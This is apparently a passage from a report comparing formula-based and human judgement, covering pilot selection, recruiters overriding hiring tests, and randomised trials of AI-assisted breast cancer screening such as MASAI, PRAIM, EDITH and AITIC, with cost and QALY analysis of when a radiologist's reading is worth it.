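1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

with the angle in radians. This assumes that the ranking and the applicants' performance in training both follow bell curves and are related in the usual linear way.

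The correlation used for the test score is 0.31, which Trent and Aguilar cite. The figure for the board is 0.19, the average validity of unstructured interviews in the previous section. This is only a stand-in, since a real board also sees the applicant's record and may do better. The last two rows are based on the assumption that the board's impression is unrelated to the test score.

| How the air force ranks applicants | Validity | Expected to finish, out of 100 |
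|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0 | 50 |
| Board's impression alone | 0.19 | 56 |
| Test score alone | 0.31 | 60 |
| Both, with the best weights | 0.36 | 62 |
| Both, with three times as much weight on the impression | 0.28 | 59 |

Choosing by score instead of by the board's impression gives four more graduates per 100 trainees. The difference grows when there are more applicants for each place. With 1,000 applicants for the 100 places, about 71 trainees would finish if the air force chose by score and 63 if it chose by impression.

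The last two rows matter most for a board that sees the score. The board's impression contains some useful information, so it could do slightly better than the score alone. But if it gives its impression too much weight, it does slightly worse than the score alone, despite having more information. Board members would find it hard to tell which was happening, because the results differ by only three trainees in 100.

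### Finishing training and flying safely

Four more graduates are a better outcome for an air force that pays for long and expensive training, and for the people who would otherwise have failed. But Bhargava and Assadi's example is about an airline, and it is persuasive because of the passengers, who need a pilot who will fly safely for decades.

Some evidence suggests that the wartime scores also predicted accidents. The Army Air Forces followed 1,883 P-38 fighter pilots through later training and found that those with high stanines had fewer accidents caused by pilot error. In the group admitted regardless of score, 20 men had accidents in training aircraft. Five of them had stanines of 7 or more, a range that produced 113 pilots, and 15 had lower stanines, a range that produced 152. That is about 4 accidents per 100 pilots in the higher range and 10 per 100 in the lower, but with so few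 accidents the difference could easily be due to chance.

All four fatal accidents involved men with stanines below 7, but three of the four were breaking flying regulations at the time. Tests of coordination and dial reading are unlikely to reveal who will break the rules. Some accidents blamed on pilots had more to do with the aircraft. On some planes, the landing gear and flap levers were so close together and so similar that pilots pulled the wrong one. Moving one of the levers would protect passengers regardless of the pilot's skill.

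The link between test scores and performance in combat was weak. The psychologists thought this was largely because combat performance is hard to measure. The number of enemy aircraft a pilot shoots down, for example, depends on how many he meets and how well others protect him.

Serious accidents are so rare that an airline could never collect enough cases to check whether its selection method prevents them. Suppose one pilot in 2,000 causes a serious accident during a career. An airline that hires 500 pilots a year would hire such a pilot about once every four years, and might wait decades to find out who it was. It can only check its method against earlier results, such as training grades, and hope that they are related to safety.

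Finishing training also depends only partly on flying ability. Among US Navy student aviators who left training, 40% dropped out at their own request, 24% did not fly well enough, and 9% failed academically. A formula that predicts completion will therefore partly predict who wants to stay, which is useful to the Navy but of little use to passengers.

Many weak candidates also never carry passengers. In the wartime experiment, most of the men whom the formula would have rejected failed in training, and airline pilots face further checks throughout their careers. The harm from choosing badly is therefore much smaller than the harm from flying badly, and the pilot example doesn't clearly distinguish them. An airline that rejects the better candidate might still hire a safe pilot.

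The example still holds up reasonably well if we compare complaints person by person, as the previous section suggested. A passenger who faces even a slightly higher risk of death has a stronger complaint than a recruiter who would have liked to use his own judgement. The pilots who will share a cockpit with the new colleague also have more at stake than the recruiter, and they too would presumably prefer the safer candidate. So if the formula makes flying safer at all, recruiters should follow it. But there is much less evidence that it makes flying safer than that it reduces failures in training.

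Airlines may also need to judge things that a trainee's test score does not cover. Many of their applicants already hold a licence and have flown for years, so they have shown that they can learn to fly. *Pilot Aptitude Assessment*, guidance for airlines, treats aptitude tests as valuable but fallible. It suggests that an assessment can also help an airline find out whether a pilot will accept a career of constant training and checking. An assessor might learn something about this by criticising a candidate's simulator flight and watching how he responds. But the accuracy of such judgments needs to be tested, and the flight surgeons' record in judging maturity and motivation is not encouraging.

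### Combining information by formula or by judgement

An assessor who watches how a candidate takes criticism is collecting information. Deciding how to weigh that information against a poor result in a tracking test is a separate task. The assessor could rate the candidate's reaction from 1 to 5, and a formula could combine that rating with the candidate's other results. People may therefore be very useful as observers even if they are bad at weighing what they observe.

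The American psychologist Paul Meehl made this distinction famous in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared predictions that experts made by thinking a case over with predictions from simple statistical rules, and found that the rules generally did as well or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts and formulas often did about equally well, and experts did substantially better in only a small minority of the studies.

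*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a review by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), is closer to the pilot's case. It covers studies in which experts and formulas used the same information to assess applicants for jobs or university places. Formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better than experts did, even when the experts knew the job and the organisation well. Because both used the same information, the difference came from how they combined it.

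Extra information can even make people's predictions worse. Bhargava and Assadi cite a large 1947 study in which predictions from test scores and an interview were 30% worse than predictions from the scores alone. They also cite experiments by Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in which people judged less accurately after an unstructured interview than they would have without one. Although anyone is free to ignore an interview, it can reduce accuracy when the interviewer learns something true but gives it too much weight, as the last row of the table above shows.

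A formula can still predict poorly in absolute terms. With a validity of 0.31, the score accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the result, so many individual predictions will be wrong. An experienced officer can easily remember low scorers who became excellent pilots, but to do better than the formula, he would have to recognise them in advance.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, so the colleague should expect him to stay home.

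The case is convincing because the colleague knows the fact for certain, the fact settles the matter almost by itself, and the formula has not already taken it into account. A selection board is in much the same position if it learns that a candidate with a PCSM score of 95 has forged his flying log. It should reject him without needing a study to justify the decision.

Most reasons for overriding a formula are weaker than a broken leg, though they can feel just as exceptional to the person deciding. A board member may feel that a candidate lacks confidence, but nervousness in front of a board is common and may have little to do with flying. He may be impressed that another candidate loves aircraft, but the written test already measures knowledge of aviation, so he would be counting the same quality twice.

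An organisation can plan for some of the decisive facts that a test score misses. The wartime air force used a separate physical examination, rather than relying on interviewers, to identify men who were medically unfit to fly. A man who failed it could not train as a pilot, whatever his stanine. If a board keeps meeting the same kind of decisive fact, it can make a rule about it or add it to the formula. It then needs discretion only for facts that nobody foresaw. Those should be rare, so a board that sets the score aside in a fifth of its cases is probably responding to something else.

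### Recruiters who set the test's answer aside

Finding out whether people's exceptions are mostly broken legs requires seeing how the exceptions turn out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li did this in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), using data from 15 firms that hired people for simple service work, similar to data entry or answering calls. The firms had bought an online test of skills, personality and reasoning, which rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the colours and were supposed to take them into account, but could still hire whomever they preferred.

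Hoffman and colleagues mainly measured how long people stayed in the job. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training, so early departures were expensive. The firms introduced the test at different places at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer.

Next they counted how often each recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Hiring a yellow applicant counts as one exception for every green applicant left unhired, and hiring a red one counts as one for every green or yellow applicant left unhired. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. For example, suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each colour. That leaves two green applicants unhired, which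 makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, so the exception rate is 2/6, or about 33%. Across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants, the average rate was 22%.

Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who stayed for less time. Among recruiters at the same location, after adjusting for the number and colour ratings of their applicants, people hired by a recruiter whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher left about 6% sooner. If recruiters had made exceptions only when they knew something important, those who made more of them should have hired people who stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues calculate that a firm whose recruiters all made few exceptions (at the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose recruiters all made many (at the 90th).

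They also looked at individual exceptions, where a recruiter passed over an applicant for a lower-rated one but hired the first applicant in a later month. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones chosen over them, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The result is clearer where recruiters had chosen red applicants, since the green and yellow applicants passed over stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red ones.

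Six of the firms also recorded output per hour, for about 62,000 workers. Recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, so there is little support for the idea that they were choosing faster workers and accepting that those workers might leave sooner.

The researchers acknowledge that they could not see job offers. A recruiter who offered the job to every green applicant, was refused by all of them and then hired a yellow one would therefore seem to have overridden the test. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis for groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the pattern remained. The study was also not an experiment, since nobody randomly assigned how much freedom recruiters had. Its results suggest that recruiters made too many exceptions on average, but some of those exceptions may have been excellent.

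The value of choice gives little reason to let these recruiters overrule the test, because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. They might still resent losing the choice, and Hoffman and colleagues warn that stricter limits could demoralise them. A firm could reduce this loss of symbolic value by limiting the number of exceptions instead of banning them.

The result is less certain to hold for pilots. Hoffman and colleagues expect private information to be worth more in skilled and complex work, and an officer who has flown for 20 years may see things in a candidate that a recruiter for a call centre would not. But the flight surgeons also had relevant expertise, and their interviews did not identify the men for whom the stanine was wrong. An air force could settle the matter with its own records. It could compare how often candidates whom a board admitted ahead of higher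 scorers finished training with how often the higher scorers who got in at a later attempt did.

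## Breast screening in which a radiologist still reads every scan

An airline might wait decades to find out whether its selection method prevents accidents, but many of the cancers that breast screening readers miss come to light within two years. Swedish researchers relied on this in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), which to their knowledge was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in the Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

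The trial ran at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022, and 105,934 women took part. Most were between 40 and 74 and had come for routine screening. After a radiographer took a woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to screening with software or to ordinary double reading. The women and the radiographers didn't know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read.

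### How the score divided the work

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), the trial's first report, describes the method. A commercial product called Transpara scored scans from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9. Two read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and the 0.7% that the software failed to score. So about 92% of the women in the software group had one reader instead of the usual two.

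On scans with a score of 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas and rated each one from 1 to 98. Radiologists had to read the scan before switching these marks on, but they could see the overall score from the start. If a scan was among the riskiest 1%, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists in both groups could refer a difficult scan to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

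Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists. They expected radiologists to call back fewer healthy women if they knew that cancer is very rare among low-scoring scans, and to overlook fewer cancers if they knew that a scan had scored 10.

### Fewer readings and more cancers

The table combines the final results with earlier ones from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

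| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the software group. Nobody measured the time saved, but it would be about 970 hours if a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume.

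They also found 76 more cancers while calling back only seven more healthy women. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers would never harm the woman, so finding more of them can lead to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade kind, which is the most likely to be harmless.

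### The 12% reduction

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower in the software group than under double reading (a ratio of 0.88). The trial did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reported the reduction as an established effect.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the software group and 93 in the other. With numbers this small, a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. The p-value was 0.41, which means that if both methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would turn up in about four out of ten such trials.

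Gommers and colleagues did establish non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. Establishing a reduction would have required an upper end below 1.00. The investigators had listed superiority as a secondary hypothesis, but the trial was too small to confirm a modest benefit. By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

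The choice of margin is a value judgement. Lång and colleagues chose 20% after considering both interval cancers and the reading workload. At the rate in the double reading group, a 20% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women. A somewhat worse result could still be defensible if radiologists are scarce and use the time they save to treat other patients. The justification would then be those patients' health, not the radiologists' interest in reading scans.

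The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). But sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women are diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists in the software group found 76 more cancers, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may well help those women, but others might never have caused any harm.

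### One product and one reading centre

A radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial cannot show how well the software would do alone. It also cannot show which part of the method helped, because radiologists got the scores and the marks at the same time as most scans went from two readers to one. A radiologist who saw the marks but not the score might have done better or worse.

All the readings took place at one unit in Malmö, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to less experienced readers, who tend to raise more false alarms. The trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer.

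Even the same product changes over time. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms*, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share was about 45% with both versions.

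### Routine screening in Germany

PRAIM, a study within Germany's screening programme, covered many more women and a wider range of equipment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists read the scans. Two radiologists read every scan, so the software did not replace anyone. A woman counted as part of the software group if at least one of her two radiologists read her scan in the software's viewer.

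The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged 57% of scans as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist cleared one of these, the software showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. She could then change her answer or keep it.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it. More than half of the additional cancers were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. PRAIM has no figures for interval cancers yet, so it is weaker evidence than MASAI that the additional cancers were worth finding.

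It is also weaker because nobody assigned the women at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software's viewer, and some of them read the scans tagged as normal in it and then switched to their old viewer for the rest. This left the comparison group with more than its share of suspicious scans. The researchers had to change their analysis plan and weight the scans differently to correct for this. Before the correction, the recall rate was higher with the software, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4, so the finding that software did not increase recalls depends on the correction. The correction held up in several tests, but random assignment would have made it unnecessary. At least one author also worked for Vara.

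### What the remaining reader adds

In MASAI, most scans got one human reading instead of two. Losing the second reading doesn't seem to have harmed the women, and it probably didn't harm the radiologists much either. Eisemann and colleagues describe screening as repetitive work in which radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer. Giving a second opinion on one more normal scan has little representative value. Removing it also didn't imply doubt about any particular radiologist's competence, since the same rule applied to everyone. The exception was the one radiologist with less than two years' experience, who was not allowed to read scans alone. That radiologist may have minded, but the restriction was for the women's safety.

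The table shows what happened to scans with different software scores, which helps show what the radiologists' judgement contributed. It covers roughly the first 40,000 women in MASAI's software group.

| Score | Readers per scan | Scans | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 259 | 6 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 181 | 30 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 416 | 208 |

Radiologists find some cancers in scans that the software rates as unlikely to show one, but very few, and they send many healthy women for further tests. Among scans with scores of 1 to 7, a radiologist read about 5,000 for each cancer found, and 43 women came back for further tests for each one who had cancer. In PRAIM, the software tagged nearly 155,000 scans in its group as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. They typically spent 16 seconds on a scan with this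 tag and 30 seconds on one with no tag or warning.

At the other end of the scale, among women with a score of 10, the radiologist's main contribution is to decide whom not to recall. If all of these women had come back for tests, the recall rate would have been at least 7%, more than three times the actual rate. The radiologists recalled 416 of the 2,875, and half of those recalled had cancer. PRAIM's safety net instead got radiologists to recall women they had already cleared. They saw 2,233 of its warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them.

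The radiologist can also use information that is not in the image. In MASAI, about 15% of the recalls in the software group were for symptoms women had reported, such as a lump. If the software gives a low score to a woman who can feel a lump, the lump is something like Meehl's broken leg. But lumps are common enough for a screening programme to have a rule about them. The Swedish programme already recalled women with symptoms unless their mammograms were clearly normal, though someone still has to judge whether a mammogram meets that standard.

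### The investigators' reasons for a human decision

Lång and colleagues give two reasons for leaving the final decision to a radiologist. It keeps false alarms down, and it is a practical way to meet legal requirements while the law and ethics of software that decides alone remain uncertain. Hernström and colleagues support the first reason with a figure from the full trial. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women whose scans were in the software's highest risk group, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

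The MASAI radiologists set aside their software's strongest warning in about 61% of cases, so they were not simply following it. In Cowgill's hiring experiment, by contrast, screeners who knew the software had recommended an applicant agreed with it 85% of the time.

The figure doesn't show that radiologists were right to dismiss the warnings, because dismissing them at random would also reduce false alarms, while missing cancers. In the first analysis, 72% of the women recalled from the highest risk group had cancer. This is better evidence, because it suggests that the radiologists chose well. But the women they cleared had no further tests at that point. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies with the same version of the software found that 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10, the highest. If that was also true in MASAI, radiologists cleared about 37 women who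 had the top score and were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. Some of those tumours were probably too faint for anyone to act on, but radiologists may have been wrong to dismiss others. Eisemann and colleagues have the same doubt about the warnings that German radiologists rejected, and plan to investigate using two to three years of follow-up.

Neither reason appeals to the value of human choice. Avoiding false alarms is about outcomes, and it would no longer justify human decisions if software could identify false alarms as well as radiologists do. The legal reason depends on rules that governments can change. The radiologists may have cared about making the decision themselves, but the investigators did not rely on that.

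Only 172 of the 106,106 women who came for screening declined to take part in MASAI, so it seems that few objected to software that helps a radiologist. But a woman had to speak up at her appointment to decline, and those who took part still had a radiologist read their scans. The low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how many would accept a result that no human had checked.

The benefit of a human decision could also shrink over time. Lång and colleagues warn that if trials show the software is safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much. A radiologist who has seen thousands of low scores turn out to be right may look less carefully at the next low-scoring scan, even though she still makes the decision.

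### Software as the second reader in Britain

One way to keep the radiologist's judgement independent is to let her read the scan before bringing in the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist with software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did (95% interval 0% to 9%), according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Recalls fell by 4%, according to Eisemann and colleagues.

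A much larger British trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), is now testing this arrangement. The University of Warwick and Cambridge University Hospitals sponsor it, according to Warwick's *EDITH* page. When the government announced the trial, the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that it would recruit nearly 700,000 women and test five AI products. The planned number is now 660,000, at about 30 screening centres.

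The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), sets out three methods. Each centre uses all three, and chance decides which one applies on a given clinic day:

- two experts read each scan, as they do now;
- one expert reads the scan, and software then takes the second reader's place and looks for cancers the expert may have missed;
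- software first rates the scan, and one expert reads it if the risk is low, or two if it is high.

The third method is close to MASAI's. Under both new methods, one or more human experts make the final decision if the readers disagree, whether the readers are two people or a person and the software. Under the third method, scans that the software rates as very high risk always go to these experts. The University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) says that at least two human experts will make final decisions about cancer detection. This presumably refers to decisions to recall, since one expert and the software can agree that a scan is clear. A woman who objects to the software can opt out and have two experts read her scan without it.

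EDITH should fill some of the gaps that MASAI left. The trial randomly assigns each centre one approved product, so the results won't depend on a single company. It will also show whether the software helps more before the expert's reading or after it, although the two methods differ in other ways too. The researchers are looking for at least one more cancer per 1,000 women and will accept no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. They agreed the limit on recalls with representatives of patients and the public, who can judge better than radiologists how many needless recalls an earlier diagnosis is worth.

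The registry lists EDITH as recruiting, with enrolment planned from May 2026 to November 2028. The main analysis will take place before the interval cancers are known and will compare cancers found and women recalled. British women are screened every three years, so the count of interval cancers will probably not be complete until late 2031.

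## Breast screening in which software clears low-risk scans alone

In MASAI and EDITH, a radiologist reads every scan, however low the software scores it. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring scans. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in March 2026.

The trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 who came for routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* explains that the researchers applied two strategies to every scan. In the first, two radiologists read the scan without software. In the second, Transpara, the product used in MASAI, scored the scan from 1 to 10. The researchers counted scans that scored 1 to 7 as normal without anyone looking at them, and two radiologists read those that scored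 8 to 10 with the software's help.

Every woman therefore had the ordinary double reading, so if the radiologists found a cancer in a scan that the software had cleared, she still got her diagnosis. AITIC can show which cancers the software would have missed on its own, but not what happens to women who receive a result that no human has checked.

### Readings saved and cancers gained

Radiologists made 63.6% fewer readings under the strategy with software than under double reading (22,768 compared with 62,602). They found 228 cancers with the software strategy, or 7.3 per 1,000 women, and 198 with double reading, or 6.3 per 1,000. The share of women recalled was also higher with the software strategy, at 5.5% compared with 4.8%. The table converts these results to a programme that screens 10,000 women.

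| Per 10,000 women | Double reading | Software clears scores 1 to 7 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans that no radiologist reads | 0 | 6,363 | +6,363 |
| Readings by radiologists | 20,000 | 7,274 | −12,726 |
| Cancers found | 63 | 73 | +10 |
| Women recalled | 480 | 551 | +71 |

Of the 71 additional women recalled, about 61 would not have cancer.

Detection rose by 15.2% (95% interval 6.6% to 24.4%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The researchers were willing to accept an increase in recalls of up to 5%, but recalls rose by 14.8% (interval 9.0% to 20.6%), according to the abstract in Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Even the lower end of that interval is above the 5% limit, so recalls failed the test for non-inferiority. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces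 workload*, mistakenly reports that they passed it.

Some of the 30 additional cancers may not have needed to be found. The strategy with software found about 16 more invasive cancers (a 10.1% increase) and about 14 more in situ cancers (a 35% increase).

AITIC also made two changes at once, letting software clear low-risk scans alone and giving radiologists its help with the rest. Clearing a scan can save readings and prevent false alarms, but it cannot find a cancer, so all the additional cancers and recalls must have come from the scans that radiologists read with the software's help. They recalled about 15% of those women. A screening programme could give radiologists the same help and still have one of them read the low-risk scans. The case for leaving those scans unread must therefore rest on the time saved and the false alarms avoided.

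### Cancers in the cleared scans

Double reading found 24 cancers that the strategy with software missed. The software had cleared the scans containing 11 of them. The other 13 were in scans that two radiologists had read with its help, so human readers made slightly more than half of these misses. The strategy with software found 54 cancers that double reading missed.

The net gain of 30 cancers is therefore 54 women who benefit minus 24 who lose. Each of the 24 has a serious complaint against the new method, because the old one would have found her cancer, but each of the 54 would have the same complaint against the old method. Since the complaints are equally serious, it seems fair to choose the method that benefits more women, and we don't need to consider radiologists' interest in reading the scans to reach that conclusion.

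The comparison is harder for the 11 cancers in the cleared scans, because a programme could have avoided those misses by having someone read the scans. Two radiologists made nearly 40,000 readings of the cleared scans, or about 3,600 for each of these cancers. At the 50 scans an hour that the MASAI investigators assumed, those readings would take about 72 hours per cancer. Whether that time is well spent depends on what else the radiologists could do with it.

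The 11 are also a minimum, because some cleared scans probably showed cancers that the double readers missed too. These would surface later as interval cancers. Every woman was screened under both strategies, so a cancer that both missed counts equally against each, and the researchers could not use interval cancers to compare them.

The changes in cancer detection and recalls differed greatly by type of scan. The unit took ordinary digital mammograms of 17,333 women and used tomosynthesis for the other 13,968. In tomosynthesis, the machine takes X-ray images from several angles and a computer combines them into thin slices through the breast. Readings fell by similar amounts, 62.1% for ordinary mammograms and 65.5% for tomosynthesis. With ordinary mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 women and recalls by 1.3 percentage points, which accounts for about 28 of the 30 additional cancers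 found and practically all the additional recalls. Neither rate changed much with tomosynthesis.

Nine of the 11 cancers in scans the software cleared were in tomosynthesis scans, or about one in every 1,000 tomosynthesis scans it cleared. The rate for ordinary mammograms was one in 5,400, close to that in MASAI, where radiologists found one cancer in about every 5,000 low-scoring scans they read. Eleven cancers are too few to be sure of the difference, and Elías-Cabot and colleagues want more research on how the software performs with tomosynthesis.

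A Norwegian study had a somewhat better result. Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial product on 30,724 past tomosynthesis scans, as Yao and Chae (2026) describe in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. If radiologists had read only the scans that the software rated as high risk, they would have done about 70% fewer readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In AITIC, the software cleared 11 cancers, or 5.6% of those that double reading found.

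Elías-Cabot and colleagues think a programme that adopts their method should add automated checks on image quality and continuous monitoring of the software if no radiologist looks at most of the scans, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*. Without a radiologist to notice a blurred scan and ask for a new one, something else has to catch the fault.

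### When a radiologist's reading is worth its cost

*Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for a hospital to organise screening. Radiologists can read every scan, software can read every scan, or software can clear the scans below a risk threshold and pass the rest to radiologists. The paper calls the third arrangement delegation because the software delegates the harder scans to radiologists. In this report, delegation refers to the same arrangement but means that radiologists delegate the easy scans to the software.

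Sharing the scans can work better than either alternative even when the software is the weaker reader. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports these results from an earlier study of past scans, in which the software also helped with the scans that it did not clear:

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Average radiologist without software | 87.2% | 93.4% |
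| Software clears some scans, radiologist reads the rest | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The software can make many mistakes on difficult scans without harming anyone, as long as it passes those scans to a radiologist. Ahsen told the University of Illinois news bureau that software is excellent at recognising straightforward low-risk mammograms, while radiologists still do better with ambiguous ones. A radiologist can correct the software when it wrongly treats a scan as suspicious, but if it wrongly clears one, nobody looks again until the woman has symptoms or comes to her next screening.

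The threshold should therefore depend on what a second look is worth. Let p be the chance that a woman with a given score has cancer. The rule that follows from Ahsen and colleagues' cost formula is that a radiologist should read her scan if

p × s × (M − F) > R + (1 − p) × f × F,

where M is the cost of a missed cancer, F the cost of follow-up tests, R the cost of the reading, s the radiologist's sensitivity and f the share of healthy women she recalls. The left side is the expected benefit of finding a cancer that the software would have cleared. The right side is the cost of the reading plus the expected cost of a false alarm.

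Ahsen and colleagues use American figures: $167 for the reading, at least $1,224 for follow-up tests and at least $756,156 for a missed cancer. Their radiologists have a sensitivity of 85.6% and recall 9.5% of healthy women. With these numbers, paying a radiologist costs the hospital less than leaving the scan unread only when p is above about 1 in 2,300. The rule assumes that the radiologist is as good at finding cancers with low scores as cancers with high ones. This probably overstates how many low-scoring cancers she would find, since most of the cancers that the software cleared in AITIC were subtle.

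Ahsen and colleagues tested the three arrangements on 25,657 mammograms from a contest in which 18 teams tried and failed to build software that could outperform radiologists. Dividing the scans between radiologists and the best program still cut the expected cost per mammogram from $498 to $344 when they assumed low software and lawsuit costs. When they assumed high costs, the figure fell from $553 to $457, and only the four best programs were worth using.

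The results also show that full automation becomes the cheapest arrangement once software is accurate enough, and that this threshold is higher where radiologists are better. The contest took place in 2016 and 2017, and current products are probably more accurate, so the case for sharing may be weaker now than these results suggest. However, the comparison is with reading by a single American radiologist, not with double reading.

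### The threshold as a value judgement

The most important number in the rule is the cost of a missed cancer, which Ahsen and colleagues set at what the hospital expects to lose in court. Their definition allows for the chance that a woman does not sue, but their figures are average payments in malpractice claims, as if every missed cancer led to one. If only one in ten did, the expected cost would fall to about $75,600, and the hospital would save money by leaving a scan unread whenever the chance of cancer was below about 1 in 225. That threshold is ten times as high as the one their figures give, though a late diagnosis would be just as bad for the woman.

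Ahsen and colleagues say that lower litigation costs make a hospital more tolerant of missed cancers. A legal cap on damages would therefore lead a hospital that minimises its costs to raise the threshold. They also show that a hospital could go back to using radiologists if courts punished software's mistakes more severely than human ones, even if the software was more accurate. Because the model is based on the hospital's budget, finding the right threshold for the women requires someone to judge how bad a missed cancer is for them, compared with a false alarm and with the other uses of a radiologist's time.

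Health economists make that judgement by measuring benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* applies this method to British breast screening. Replacing one of the two readers with software would save £31 per woman over her lifetime and add 0.00019 QALYs. Replacing both would save £160 and add 0.00009 QALYs. Keeping one reader would therefore add 0.0001 QALYs per woman, or about 53 minutes of healthy life, and cost £129 more than using software alone. At £20,000 per QALY, that health gain is worth only £2, so software alone is better value. On these figures, keeping the reader would be justified only if a QALY were worth at least about £1.3 million.

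But the 53 minutes is an average. Nearly all the women lose nothing, and a few lose years of life because of a late diagnosis. Saving money this way harms those few women, but a health service can still defend the choice if it uses the money to save more years of life for other patients.

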